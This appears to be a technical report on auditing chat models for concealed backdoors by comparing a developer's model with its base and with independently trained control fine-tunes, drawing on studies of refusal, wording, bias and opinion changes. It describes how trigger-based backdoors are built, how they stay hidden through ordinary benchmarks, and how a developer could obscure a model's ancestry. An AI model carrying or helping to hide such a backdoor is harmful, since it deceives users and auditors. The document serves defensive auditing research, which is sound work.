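# Independent fine-tunes of the same base model as a control for ordinary post-training changes

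## Why a comparison with the base model is not enough

Independent fine-tunes are chat assistants that trusted parties train from the same base model as a company's own assistant. Turning a base model into an assistant changes it in hundreds of ways, nearly all of them innocent. An auditor can use the independent fine-tunes as controls to set those changes aside and examine what remains. They serve the same purpose as the comparison group in a drug trial. Some patients would recover without the drug, so a doctor who watches only the treated patients will credit the drug with every recovery.

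### Base models, chat models and triggers

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can reliably do only one thing, continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions of the same sort. It may also fail to recognise a conversation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, produced gibberish when given prompts in chat format, because it could not parse the format's special markers.

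Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The developer then uses preference tuning to train the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, for example by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs directly. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Companies that release both their base and chat models for download seldom publish the post-training data.

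Somebody can also use post-training to teach a model a behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. If whoever planted the behaviour means it to stay unnoticed the rest of the time, it is a concealed conditional behaviour, or backdoor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) built harmless backdoors by training small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one, except when a trigger is present. In an eighth of the training examples, the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agreed with the user. If a user asks such a model for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, it answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

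Ordinary testing is poor at catching backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that evaluators can expose a steady political slant by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly, but a backdoor can stay inactive through the whole evaluation. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tied a hidden behaviour to the date in the model's context. They compared each poisoned model with a benign twin, trained by the same recipe on the same conversations without the poisoned half. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual honesty, the larger of their two poisoned models came within 0.3 points of its twin. Benchmarks average over ordinary use, where the backdoor had almost no visible effect.

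In a joint report on models from the People's Republic of China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that their behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect.

### What a list of differences contains

Model diffing means comparing two models' outputs, activations (the internal signals a model computes while reading a prompt) or weights to find out what training changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares it to version control in software, where a reviewer reads only the lines that changed. It appeals to auditors because they don't have to guess in advance what the problem will be.

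Jiralerspong and Bricken compared chat models from different companies. Without searching for either, they found an internal feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the two models differ in architecture, pretraining text and post-training, so the comparison cannot show which stage of development produced either feature. Comparing a chat model with its own base model rules out pretraining as the source of any difference. It also leaves less to explain. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) point out in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that fine-tuning typically uses far less computation than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, which should be easier to understand than the whole model.

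Comparing a model with its base narrows the search but still leaves many differences to examine. For example, an auditor might find that a chat model refuses more requests than its base, hedges more, writes in bullet points, and produces weaker code when the prompt mentions a certain ministry. Only the last difference warrants investigation, but in a real audit the list would be far longer and nothing in it would distinguish that difference from the others.

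Of the other items, refusal is the one that any post-training would most likely have produced. Dumas and colleagues found several refusal features in a chat model that were not in its base, each sensitive to a different sort of request. The evidence on formatting is mixed. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models overproduced numbered lists, but relative to human writing, not a base model. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared a base model directly with its post-trained version on ten essay topics and found less markdown after post-training, contrary to the usual account. Llama 3.1 8B used 28 markdown features (headings, bullets and the like) as a base model and only 5 after Meta's post-training.

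Formatting habits also differ between companies. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) cites a test in which a classifier picked a model's family out of four from its markdown alone. It was right 77.7% of the time for chat models and 38.5% for base models, compared with 25% for guessing. So post-training introduces formatting habits that differ by developer. A difference of this kind could remain after comparison with any number of controls and still be harmless.

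Hedging, the remaining item on the invented list, may not be an ordinary post-training change. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* found no rise in hedging language comparable to the rise in lists, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which chat models were overconfident compared with base models. Common beliefs about chat models are therefore a weak basis for crossing items off the list.

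A comparison with the base model can pick up ordinary changes from fine-tuning and miss the one that matters. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tried two automatic diffing methods on a model that researchers had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Both methods correctly reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes broke down into repetition, but neither reported the assumption about the user.

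Comparing a chat model with its base also makes it hard to separate the effects of training from those of prompting. A base model cannot take part in a chat, as two chat models both can, so the researcher has to prompt it differently. *Steering grids* gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base plain text with an instruction in front and gave the chat version its proper format. On questions about its own nature, the chat version used the word "philosophy" in 34% of answers and the base in fewer than 9%, but the paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the two effects there. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) had the same problem with programming tasks. Post-trained models from two Chinese families went through the cycle of editing, testing, recovering from errors and submitting more reliably than their bases did, but the base models had worked under a different protocol, so the paper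 calls its comparison descriptive.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) write in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that comparing the base and chat models is not enough to distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from any other effect of post-training. They state this as a limit on their own findings, which include a modest sign of censorship in Qwen2.5.

### Comparing three kinds of model

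Under the proposal, the auditor obtains one or more control models in addition to the base model and the developer's chat model. Control models are chat models that trusted parties trained from the same base, independently of the developer and with published data and code.

Comparing the developer's chat model with the base model shows everything that the developer's post-training changed, for whatever reason. Comparing the controls with the base model shows the ordinary changes that independent post-training also tends to produce. The auditor can then compare the developer's chat model with the controls to see where it differs from them.

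In symbols, let *b*, *d* and *c* be the rates at which the base, the developer's chat model and a control show some behaviour. Then

*d* − *c* = (*d* − *b*) − (*c* − *b*).

The auditor still needs the base model, even though the base rate cancels. Suppose, in another invented case, that the developer's model criticises a certain government in 5% of answers and the control does so in 40%. If the base model's rate is also 40%, the developer's post-training lowered the rate and the control's left it unchanged. If the base model's rate is 5%, the developer's post-training left the rate unchanged and the control's raised it. The gap between the developer's model and the control is 35 points in both cases, but only the first is a developer-specific difference, meaning a difference from the base that the developer's chat model shows and the controls do not.

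Du and colleagues measured refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and two models fine-tuned from it. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted the answers that opened with a refusal phrase. The base model refused 21%, Meta's chat model refused 98%, and an independent model trained with only the SFT stage of Tulu 3, an open recipe, refused 99%. An auditor who saw only the first two results would learn that Meta's post-training raised refusal by 77 points and might wonder how. The third result shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce an increase that large, so nothing is left to explain, at least on this rather crude measure, which counts how often a model refuses and ignores what it says next.

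*SilentCall* also used its benign twin to explain a drop in ability. The larger poisoned models lost 6 to 8 points on a test of tool use, which might have looked like damage from the poison. The twin lost about as much, so Pallakonda and colleagues attribute the loss to fine-tuning. Their twin matched the suspect model more closely than an outside auditor's normally could, because they had the suspect's training recipe and most of its data. They note that a developer's documentation can misstate the recipe, and that they did not test how close a match their weight comparison needs.

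No published audit appears to have run the whole three-way procedure on a released Chinese model, though there are findings it could be used to examine. In October 2026, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application when the prompt named a US defence contractor as the customer instead of a Chinese one. The figure comes from *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), a case study by Hirundo, a company that sells a remedy for such flaws. Hirundo altered the model and the gap closed, from which Luria concludes that the fault lies in the weights. That is probably right, but pretraining and post-training both change the weights. Measuring the same gap in the base model and in a few control fine-tunes would help to tell whether Alibaba's post-training contributed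 to it, though not whether the gap was intended.

### Interpreting a difference and finding one

In the Qwen3-Coder case, somebody had already thought of changing the customer's nationality. The control helps an auditor interpret a difference after a test like this reveals one, but it does not by itself find an unknown trigger. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the developer's model and the controls will all behave normally, and the comparison will show nothing suspicious.

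An auditor has no realistic chance of guessing an arbitrary trigger phrase. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long for a model with a vocabulary of 49,152, and there are about 6 × 10^18 sequences of that length. The auditor needs another search method, and existing methods tend to return leads rather than the trigger itself. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to produce a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Their detector, which compares the suspect model's activations with those of a reference model, ranked a group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts first among 518 groups. A person could use that ranking to decide what to investigate. But the researchers do not expect the detector to locate a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because there would be no related prompts to reveal it.

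Clean fine-tunes of the same base model can make a search for a backdoor more precise. Khilar's method ranks every token by how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's early processing of it. The ranking is nearly useless on its own because most of what it picks up has nothing to do with a backdoor: two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base gave rankings that correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore used several clean fine-tunes to calculate each token's normal score and spread, then measured how many standard deviations above normal the suspect model's score was. "Ledger" then ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The experiments used a synthetic task and models far smaller than the ones companies deploy.

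### False alarms and misses

A control can mislead the auditor by being too different from the developer's model or by being too much like it.

If the control's post-training differs too much from the developer's, the comparison can raise a false alarm. This problem is called recipe mismatch, and it covers any difference in data, algorithm or scale. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) shows how much the algorithm alone can change a result. The study post-trained three models that read images and measured how often they declined to answer when the picture did not settle the question. After SFT or ORPO (a method that combines imitation and preference tuning in one step), the rate was between 83.9% and 94.9%. After DPO, it was 88.7% for one model, 40.4% for another and 31.1% for the third. If a developer had trained the third model with DPO and the control had used SFT, an auditor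 would have found a gap of more than 50 points without any wrongdoing. Haselhorst and colleagues also expect some divergence on sensitive prompts between any two independently tuned chat models, because the models handle refusals differently.

If the control is so similar to the developer's model that it has the behaviour too, *d* − *c* is close to zero and the behaviour goes undetected. The control may be contaminated, meaning it picked up the behaviour in its own training. Or both models may have inherited the behaviour from the base, perhaps because an attacker had seeded public text that the developer later used for pretraining.

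Adding controls trained with more varied recipes helps reduce false alarms, because the auditor can see how much the changes from innocent post-training vary. The extra controls do not help with behaviour inherited from the base model.

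## What independent fine-tunes of one base change alike

Comparing a developer's chat model with control models is useful only if separate teams, starting from the same base model, make many of the same changes. Otherwise, the controls would remove little from the auditor's list. Studies of open models suggest that different teams' post-training does change an assistant's wording and refusals in similar ways and narrows the range of its answers. However, the size of these changes depends a good deal on the training recipe, which can also affect the direction in which a model moves on political questions.

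### Wording

In an early test, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how often a chat model chooses a token that its base model would not have chosen. The chat model answers a question *q* by taking its most probable token at every step, which produces the tokens *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on. For each token *o*ₜ, the researchers give the base model the question and the chat model's answer up to that point, *q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁. The base rank of *o*ₜ is its place when the base model orders all possible next tokens by probability. A token is unshifted if its base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3.

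The researchers applied this measure to three pairs of models with seven billion weights each. They compared the base model Llama 2 with Meta's own Llama-2-Chat and with Vicuna, an outside team's fine-tune, and they compared Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. In every pair, only 5% to 7% of tokens shifted, and words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here" recurred among them. Most of the shifted tokens concerned style, including greetings, transitions, openings of lists, apologies and warnings. Tokens that stated facts seldom shifted. For example, when Llama-2-Chat named the Chihuahua in one answer, the base model also gave that word the highest probability.

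Meta used reinforcement learning from human feedback after SFT, while Vicuna's team used SFT alone, so the resemblance held across substantially different training methods. It also extended to Mistral, which suggests that these words result from training a model to be an assistant and depend little on the particular base.

A small share of shifted tokens can still reflect a large change in behaviour. The base model is always given the chat model's answer so far. If that answer opens with "I cannot", the base model will probably continue the refusal by itself, and only the opening counts as shifted. This fits the finding that shifts are most common early in an answer and become rarer as it goes on. The similar totals also don't show that Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna changed in the same way on the same question, because the researchers measured each chat model along its own answers.

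Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, offer a partial explanation of why teams converge. Using the same cut-off, a base rank above 3, on Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo, they found that base models are usually uncertain at the positions where chat models disagree with them. On school mathematics problems, when the largest Llama 2 base model gave its top token a probability below 10%, Meta's chat version disagreed with it more than 90% of the time. Post-training seems mostly to settle choices that pretraining left open, such as whether to start with "Sure" or go straight to the answer. If so, a shift at a position where the base model was confident would be more unusual and would deserve an auditor's attention sooner, although Fei and colleagues were building a way to steer base models and did not test this use.

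Models also get worse at predicting general text when they learn an assistant's manner. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, on about 80 million words from websites, books, code and other sources. Perplexity rose from 9.9 to 13.9 in the smaller Llama 2 model after Meta's post-training, and from 9.8 to 12.8 in an OLMo 2 model of the same size after post-training. The two models have different bases and developers, so the result supports only the general direction of the change.

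### Refusal and truthfulness

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the independent Tulu 3 SFT model refuse harmful requests at nearly the same rate. Du and colleagues also investigated whether the two models refuse by the same internal means. At each layer a model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged these points over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result, *r*, is a refusal direction. To remove it from a representation *h*, they subtract the part of *h* that lies along it:

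*h* → *h* − *r̂*(*r̂* · *h*),

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. If the model really refuses by way of this direction, it should now comply with harmful requests. Adding *r* instead should make it refuse harmless ones.

All three models share an architecture, so the researchers could apply the direction from one model to another. The results in Meta's model are below.

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
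|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Meta's Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 95% | 8% |

Removing the Tulu 3 model's refusal direction from Meta's model lowers refusal by 62 points, compared with 97 for Meta's own direction and 3 for the base model's. The two teams' post-training therefore produced similar ways of refusing, which the base model's direction hardly captures.

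Part of the remaining 36% may reflect how poorly a single direction captures refusal in the Tulu 3 model, rather than anything peculiar to Meta's model. Removing the Tulu 3 direction from the Tulu 3 model itself lowers refusal only from 99% to 79%. The two models differ more clearly on harmless requests. Adding the base model's direction made the Tulu 3 model refuse 85% of them but Meta's model only 8%, which suggests that Meta's post-training moved the representation of refusal further from the base model's. This difference is not suspicious, because Meta used different data and added further training stages, though the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

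Fine-tuning by both teams barely changed how the models handle truth. Du and colleagues found a truthfulness direction in the same way, from true and false statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and used it to classify new statements from the model's activations. Over six sets of statements, a classifier built on the base model's activations did about as well on each chat model as one built on that model's own activations, with a gap of less than four points in every case. The base model's direction could also steer either chat model from "true" to "false" and back about as effectively as the chat model's own direction. The places in the network where the models retrieve facts hardly moved either.

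For an auditor, knowing what ordinary post-training leaves unchanged is as useful as knowing what it changes. A developer's model whose truthfulness direction differed from the base model's would stand out if the controls had kept theirs. Confidence is harder to classify as changed or unchanged. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence without changing its top prediction, in base and chat models. They concluded that these neurons do not explain the known differences in confidence, and left the cause open.

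### Predictability

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) is the closest match to the three-way comparison. West and Potts tested the Llama 3.1 base model, Meta's Instruct model and three versions of Tulu 3 (after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe), all at two sizes. In this comparison, Meta's Instruct model is the developer's chat model and the Tulu models are controls.

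When West and Potts asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, every chat model strongly favored 7. The base model also favored 7, but the chat models' choices departed from an even spread by roughly ten times as much or more. In lists of ten random numbers, the base model most often repeated a number three times, as a true random process does, while every chat model most often produced no repeats. Because the independent fine-tunes also strongly favor 7, the preference isn't a clue to anything specific to Meta's chat model, though an auditor who had only Meta's two models might mistake it for one.

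The researchers also had the models play rock paper scissors and a hiding game against a program that could see the model's probability for each move. A predictable player loses badly to such an opponent. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. Perfectly random play would score 0 in rock paper scissors and about 71 in the hiding game.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hiding game, 8B | Hiding game, 70B |
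|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Meta Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu 3, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

All sixteen chat-model scores are below the corresponding base score, so the direction of the change is dependable, but its size varies between fine-tunes. In rock paper scissors at 70B, Meta's model scores 29 points below the Tulu model that stopped after SFT, but only 16.5 points below the finished Tulu model. In the hiding game at 8B, the finished Tulu model scores much further below the base than Meta's does. An auditor who relied on only one of these controls could report a large excess, a small one or a shortfall.

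Sometimes fine-tunes of the same base model even change it in opposite directions. At 70B, Meta's model produced lists of numbers that were less evenly spread than the base model's, while all three Tulu models produced more evenly spread lists. This difference is developer-specific by definition, but it seems very unlikely that anyone wanted it.

### Variety

Post-training also makes a model's answers to the same question more alike. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 models and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. After SFT, the answers were already close to paraphrases of one another, and DPO and RLVR made them only a little more similar. The questions that drew the most uniform answers after SFT also drew the most uniform answers after the later stages.

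In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three lines of post-training with their shared 7B OLMo 3 base, measuring variety of meaning over 15 tasks. They found that when variety is lost depends on the training recipe. In the Think line, which learns to reason at length before answering, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO only another 4%. In the Instruct line, which answers directly, SFT removed 38% and DPO 23%. The two finished models were still almost equal, retaining 38% and 34%. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% on average.

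So a control that stops after SFT may be much more varied than a finished chat model, and a control trained by reinforcement learning alone may hardly show the change. Karouzos and colleagues' lines are less independent than an auditor would like, because they all come from the OLMo team and the Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint. This could help explain why the Think and Instruct lines end up nearly the same.

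### How the base model shapes the common changes

Independent fine-tunes could resemble each other because their developers all want an assistant, or because the base model already has tendencies that any fine-tuning brings out. The second explanation matters to an auditor because it would mean that some changes are ordinary for one base model but unusual for another.

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that taught it only the format, leaving out the five subjects they planned to test. The fine-tuned model still favoured particular images for four of the five. The base model also favoured particular images. When the prompt began like an assistant's reply, with "Sure! Happy to help", it compared time to a river in 87% of cases. Adding a single training example that compared time to a sandwich had almost no effect on the fine-tuned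 model, which still favoured the river image. It adopted the sandwich image only when the researchers included the same example five to seven times.

The favourites sometimes differed among the base model, the researchers' fine-tune and Meta's chat model. Fortier and colleagues suspect that a base model holds several competing associations and that different training data bring out different ones. Two fine-tunes may therefore both have a favourite, but not the same one.

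Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, directly compared the effects of the base model and the fine-tuning data. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each with a well-known fine-tune on its own public dataset (Tulu-2 for OLMo, Flan for T5). They fine-tuned each base on both datasets, three times per dataset with different random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. They then scored the twelve resulting models and the two originals for 32 cognitive biases.

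Each score compares answers to two versions of a question, one neutral and one with a bias-inducing element. To test anchoring, for example, the second version mentions an irrelevant figure of 74% before the request for an allocation. Scores run from −1 to 1. Zero means no bias, and a positive score means the model errs the way people tend to.

The models grouped by base more than by data. On a standard measure of how well groups hold together, which also runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base scored 0.104, by data 0.028 and at random 0.014. The groups are loose, but the researchers found the same pattern in six fully fine-tuned models that outside teams made from Llama 2 and Mistral.

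On logically valid arguments, fine-tuning moved belief bias (judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is) in opposite directions in OLMo and T5. OLMo's score fell from 0.04 in the base model to −0.32 in its original fine-tune, while T5's rose from −0.03 to 0.50. All six of the researchers' OLMo fine-tunes also had negative scores, including the three trained on T5's data, and all six T5 fine-tunes had positive ones. The fall is therefore an ordinary change for OLMo, which only controls made from OLMo could have revealed. Without them, an auditor might have suspected that OLMo's developer had done something odd.

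### Why one control is not enough

The same experiment also shows how much two fine-tunes can differ when they share a base model and a source of training data. Itzhak and colleagues averaged the scores of the three runs on each model's usual dataset and compared the averages with the original fine-tune's scores across all the biases. The correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Squared, these correlations mean that the averages account for about a quarter of the variation in the original's scores for OLMo and about a third for T5.

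An auditor's control would normally be less similar to the developer's model than these reruns were to the original, and relying on a single control can be badly misleading. T5's original fine-tune scored 0.90 for in-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. The three reruns scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. An auditor who used only the first rerun as a control would find the original's score extraordinary, while one who used only the third would find it a little high. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed these differences, since the reruns had identical scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

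Repeating the run exposes this kind of scatter but cannot correct a fault that all the runs share. For the endowment effect (overvaluing something because one owns it), the OLMo reruns scored −0.49, −0.49 and −0.66, while the original scored −0.01. These three controls agree closely with each other but not with the original, even though nobody tampered with any of the models.

The researchers' shortcuts may explain some of this. To save computing, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and they cut the Flan dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that their models achieved at least 85% of the original fine-tunes' gain on MMLU, but the models could still behave differently from the originals. The correlations may therefore understate how well a faithful repeat would match. The smaller dataset cannot be the whole explanation,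 because it affected only the Flan runs and the correlation was lower for OLMo.

An auditor therefore needs repeats of one recipe with new seeds, which show how much chance contributes, as well as controls from varied recipes.

### Opinions

An auditor looking for political slant can expect the least help from changes that the fine-tunes share. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two popular public datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and a chatbot) and Alpaca (machine-written tasks and answers). They asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, five times over, and had GPT-4o judge how far each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

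Training the 3B Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. Training the same base on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised support for immigration by 0.15. The researchers think WildChat makes models neutral because its answers come from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. On WildChat, neutrality was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps.

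Preference tuning on UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, had less effect. On abortion, immigration and climate change, DPO moved the probability of any stance by at most 0.13. SimPO, a related method, raised support on climate change by 0.27, so Bhatia and colleagues' description of the changes from standard preference tuning as minimal fits DPO better than SimPO. They attribute the small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually express similar values. When they built pairs that differed in values, preference tuning did change the models' stances, and the outcome depended on the algorithm.

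A developer's model may be much more neutral about immigration than a control trained on Alpaca only because the developer trained on conversations like those in WildChat. An auditor can conclude little from a gap in stated opinions without knowing how much those opinions vary among controls with different SFT data.

### Ordinary changes and changes that depend on the recipe

The table applies to post-training that includes SFT on assistant-style answers. Models that go straight from the base to reinforcement learning show little of the usual change in variety, and they may show few of the other ordinary changes. Where the evidence on size comes from different base models, some of the variation may be due to the base.

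| Behaviour | Change to expect from any such post-training | What varies by recipe | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Stock assistant phrases displace the base model's first choice, mostly early in an answer | Little, in the pairs studied | Lin and colleagues |
| Predicting ordinary text | Becomes harder | The size of the loss | Tjuatja and Neubig |
| Refusing harmful requests | Rises sharply, through a direction that fine-tunes largely share | How far that direction departs from the base model's | Du and colleagues |
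| Internal handling of truth and facts | Very little | Very little | Du and colleagues |
| Random choices and games | A preference for 7, fewer repeats, more predictable play | The size of the change, usually smallest after SFT alone; how evenly lists of numbers are spread | West and Potts |
| Variety of answers | Falls by more than half in finished models | The stage at which it falls | Karouzos and colleagues |
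| Cognitive biases | Patterns that tend to follow the base model | The strength of a bias and sometimes its direction, even between runs of one recipe | Itzhak and colleagues |
| Opinions on contested topics | No common direction | Mostly the SFT data; sometimes the preference data and algorithm | Bhatia and colleagues |

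## Choosing and training the control models

Before downloading or training any controls, the auditor should check that the released base really is the ancestor of the developer's chat model.

### Confirming the common ancestor

The quickest check is to compare the two models' configuration files, which give the number and size of their layers, and their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. These should be identical, apart from a few tokens that developers add for the chat format. A mismatch rules out simple descent, but a match proves little because developers reuse their designs. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, pretrained OLMo 3 separately from OLMo 2, although the two have the same tokenizer and much the same architecture.

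The weights give stronger evidence. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measured the gap between a base model and its chat model as

σ = Σ|*w* − *w*′| / (Σ|*w*| + Σ|*w*′|),

where *w* is a weight in the base model and *w*′ is the corresponding weight in the chat model. Identical models would give 0. Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's Instruct model gave an average of 0.016, and every pair the researchers tested gave less than 0.05, with smaller gaps in larger models. The denominator counts both models' weights, so 0.016 means that post-training moved a typical weight by about 3% of a typical weight's size.

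Unrelated models should be much further apart. If their weights followed the same bell curve around zero, σ would be about 0.71, because the difference between two independent draws is on average √2 times the size of one draw and the denominator adds the sizes of two draws. A large σ does not quite prove separate origins, though, because a developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could reorder the neurons in a layer and adjust the neighbouring layers to match. This would not happen by accident, but it would raise σ for a true descendant without changing its outputs.

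Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned base models on about 2,000 examples and added the resulting weight changes to the corresponding chat models. This raised the average benchmark score of all 13 text models they tried, for instance from 68.0 to 69.4 for Qwen3-4B. An auditor could use this kind of transfer as a second test of ancestry, since changes learned in one model ought to be useless or harmful in an unrelated one. But the researchers were trying to improve chat models and did not test unrelated pairs.

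These tests can show that two models share an ancestor, but not that the released base is the chat model's direct parent. After its main pretraining, OLMo 3 went through a further stage on 100 billion tokens, which included instructions and worked reasoning, and then another to help it handle long documents. Ai2 released the results of every stage. A less open developer could release the model from before such a stage but post-train the one from after it, and σ might still be small.

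Controls trained from that released base would lack the hidden stage. The comparison could still show differences, but the auditor could conclude only that they arose somewhere between the released base and the chat model, not that post-training caused them. Measuring σ for the controls as well may help the auditor notice a hidden stage. If the developer's model has moved several times as far from the base as any control has, it may have gone through a hidden stage or unusually heavy post-training.

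Sometimes the base model isn't public. According to *Olmo 3*, an Interconnects post about the release of the Olmo 3 family, Alibaba released no base for Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-Next, probably for competitive reasons in the case of the 32B model. The auditor could study a smaller Qwen3 model with a public base, but the findings might not hold for the larger one.

### Finding existing fine-tunes

An existing fine-tune saves the cost of training, but the auditor must establish which checkpoint, or saved version of a model, its makers started from. A fine-tune of the developer's chat model can't serve as a control because it starts with everything the developer's post-training added, including any planted behaviour, and further training may remove only some of this.

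Two fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 70B show how hard it can be for an auditor to predict which habits a fine-tune will inherit from its starting model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) notes that Nous Research's Hermes 3 started from the base model, while NVIDIA's Nemotron started from Meta's Instruct model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Nemotron refused 84.4%, close to the Instruct model's 80.6%, while Hermes 3 refused 54.7%. But on a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, Nemotron refused only 36.3%, while the Instruct model refused 80.0%.

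The starting checkpoint can also change partway through a project. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, repeated the three post-training stages of OLMo 3 7B Instruct. Its SFT run started from the base model, but its DPO run started from Ai2's SFT checkpoint and its reinforcement learning run from Ai2's DPO checkpoint. That suited the study's purpose, but only the SFT run would count as a control in an audit of Ai2's model.

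A model's name may not identify the checkpoint it was fine-tuned from. When Lambert and colleagues compared their SFT models with other groups' fine-tunes of "Llama 3", some of the models came from version 3.0 and others from 3.1, which have different base checkpoints. Alibaba gives its base models names such as "Qwen3-14B-Base", so a fine-tune described as "based on Qwen3-14B" may have started from the chat model.

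Weight distances can also help show whether a fine-tune started from the base or the chat model. It should be closer to the one it started from, because its distance from the other includes the developer's changes as well as its own. This can fail if a fine-tune that started from the base moved much further than the developer's model did and in a similar direction, so the auditor should also look for a statement from the fine-tune's makers.

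The table lists some fine-tunes an auditor might consider. The last three are possible controls for audits of Chinese models, but the auditor should not use any of them before confirming its starting checkpoint and finding its data and code.

| Fine-tune | Starting point | Use as a control |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8B, 70B, 405B) | Llama 3.1 base | Suitable for Meta's Instruct models, with a checkpoint after each stage |
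| Hermes 3 | Llama 3.1 base | Right ancestry; check how much of the recipe is public |
| Nemotron 70B | Meta's Instruct model | Unsuitable |
| SFT run in *WildTrace* | OLMo 3 7B base | Suitable for Ai2's Instruct model |
| Tulu 3's SFT data on Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B base | Right ancestry, but the Tulu 3 release includes only the Llama models, so the auditor would have to repeat the training |
| INTELLECT-3, from Prime Intellect | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | Promising if confirmed |
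| Hermes 4 14B, from Nous Research | Qwen3-14B | Doubtful, since this is the chat model's name |
| NVIDIA's Qwen3 fine-tunes | Differs by model | Check each one separately |

### The Tulu 3 recipe

For most Chinese base models, the auditor will probably have to train at least some of the controls. Tulu 3, also from Ai2, is a good place to start because Lambert and colleagues published the data, code, intermediate models and settings for the final runs.

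| Stage | Training data | Learning rate (8B / 70B) | Batch size | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 prompts with answers | 5 × 10⁻⁶ / 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | 2 passes |
| DPO | 271,409 pairs for 8B; 334,302 for 70B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 1 pass |
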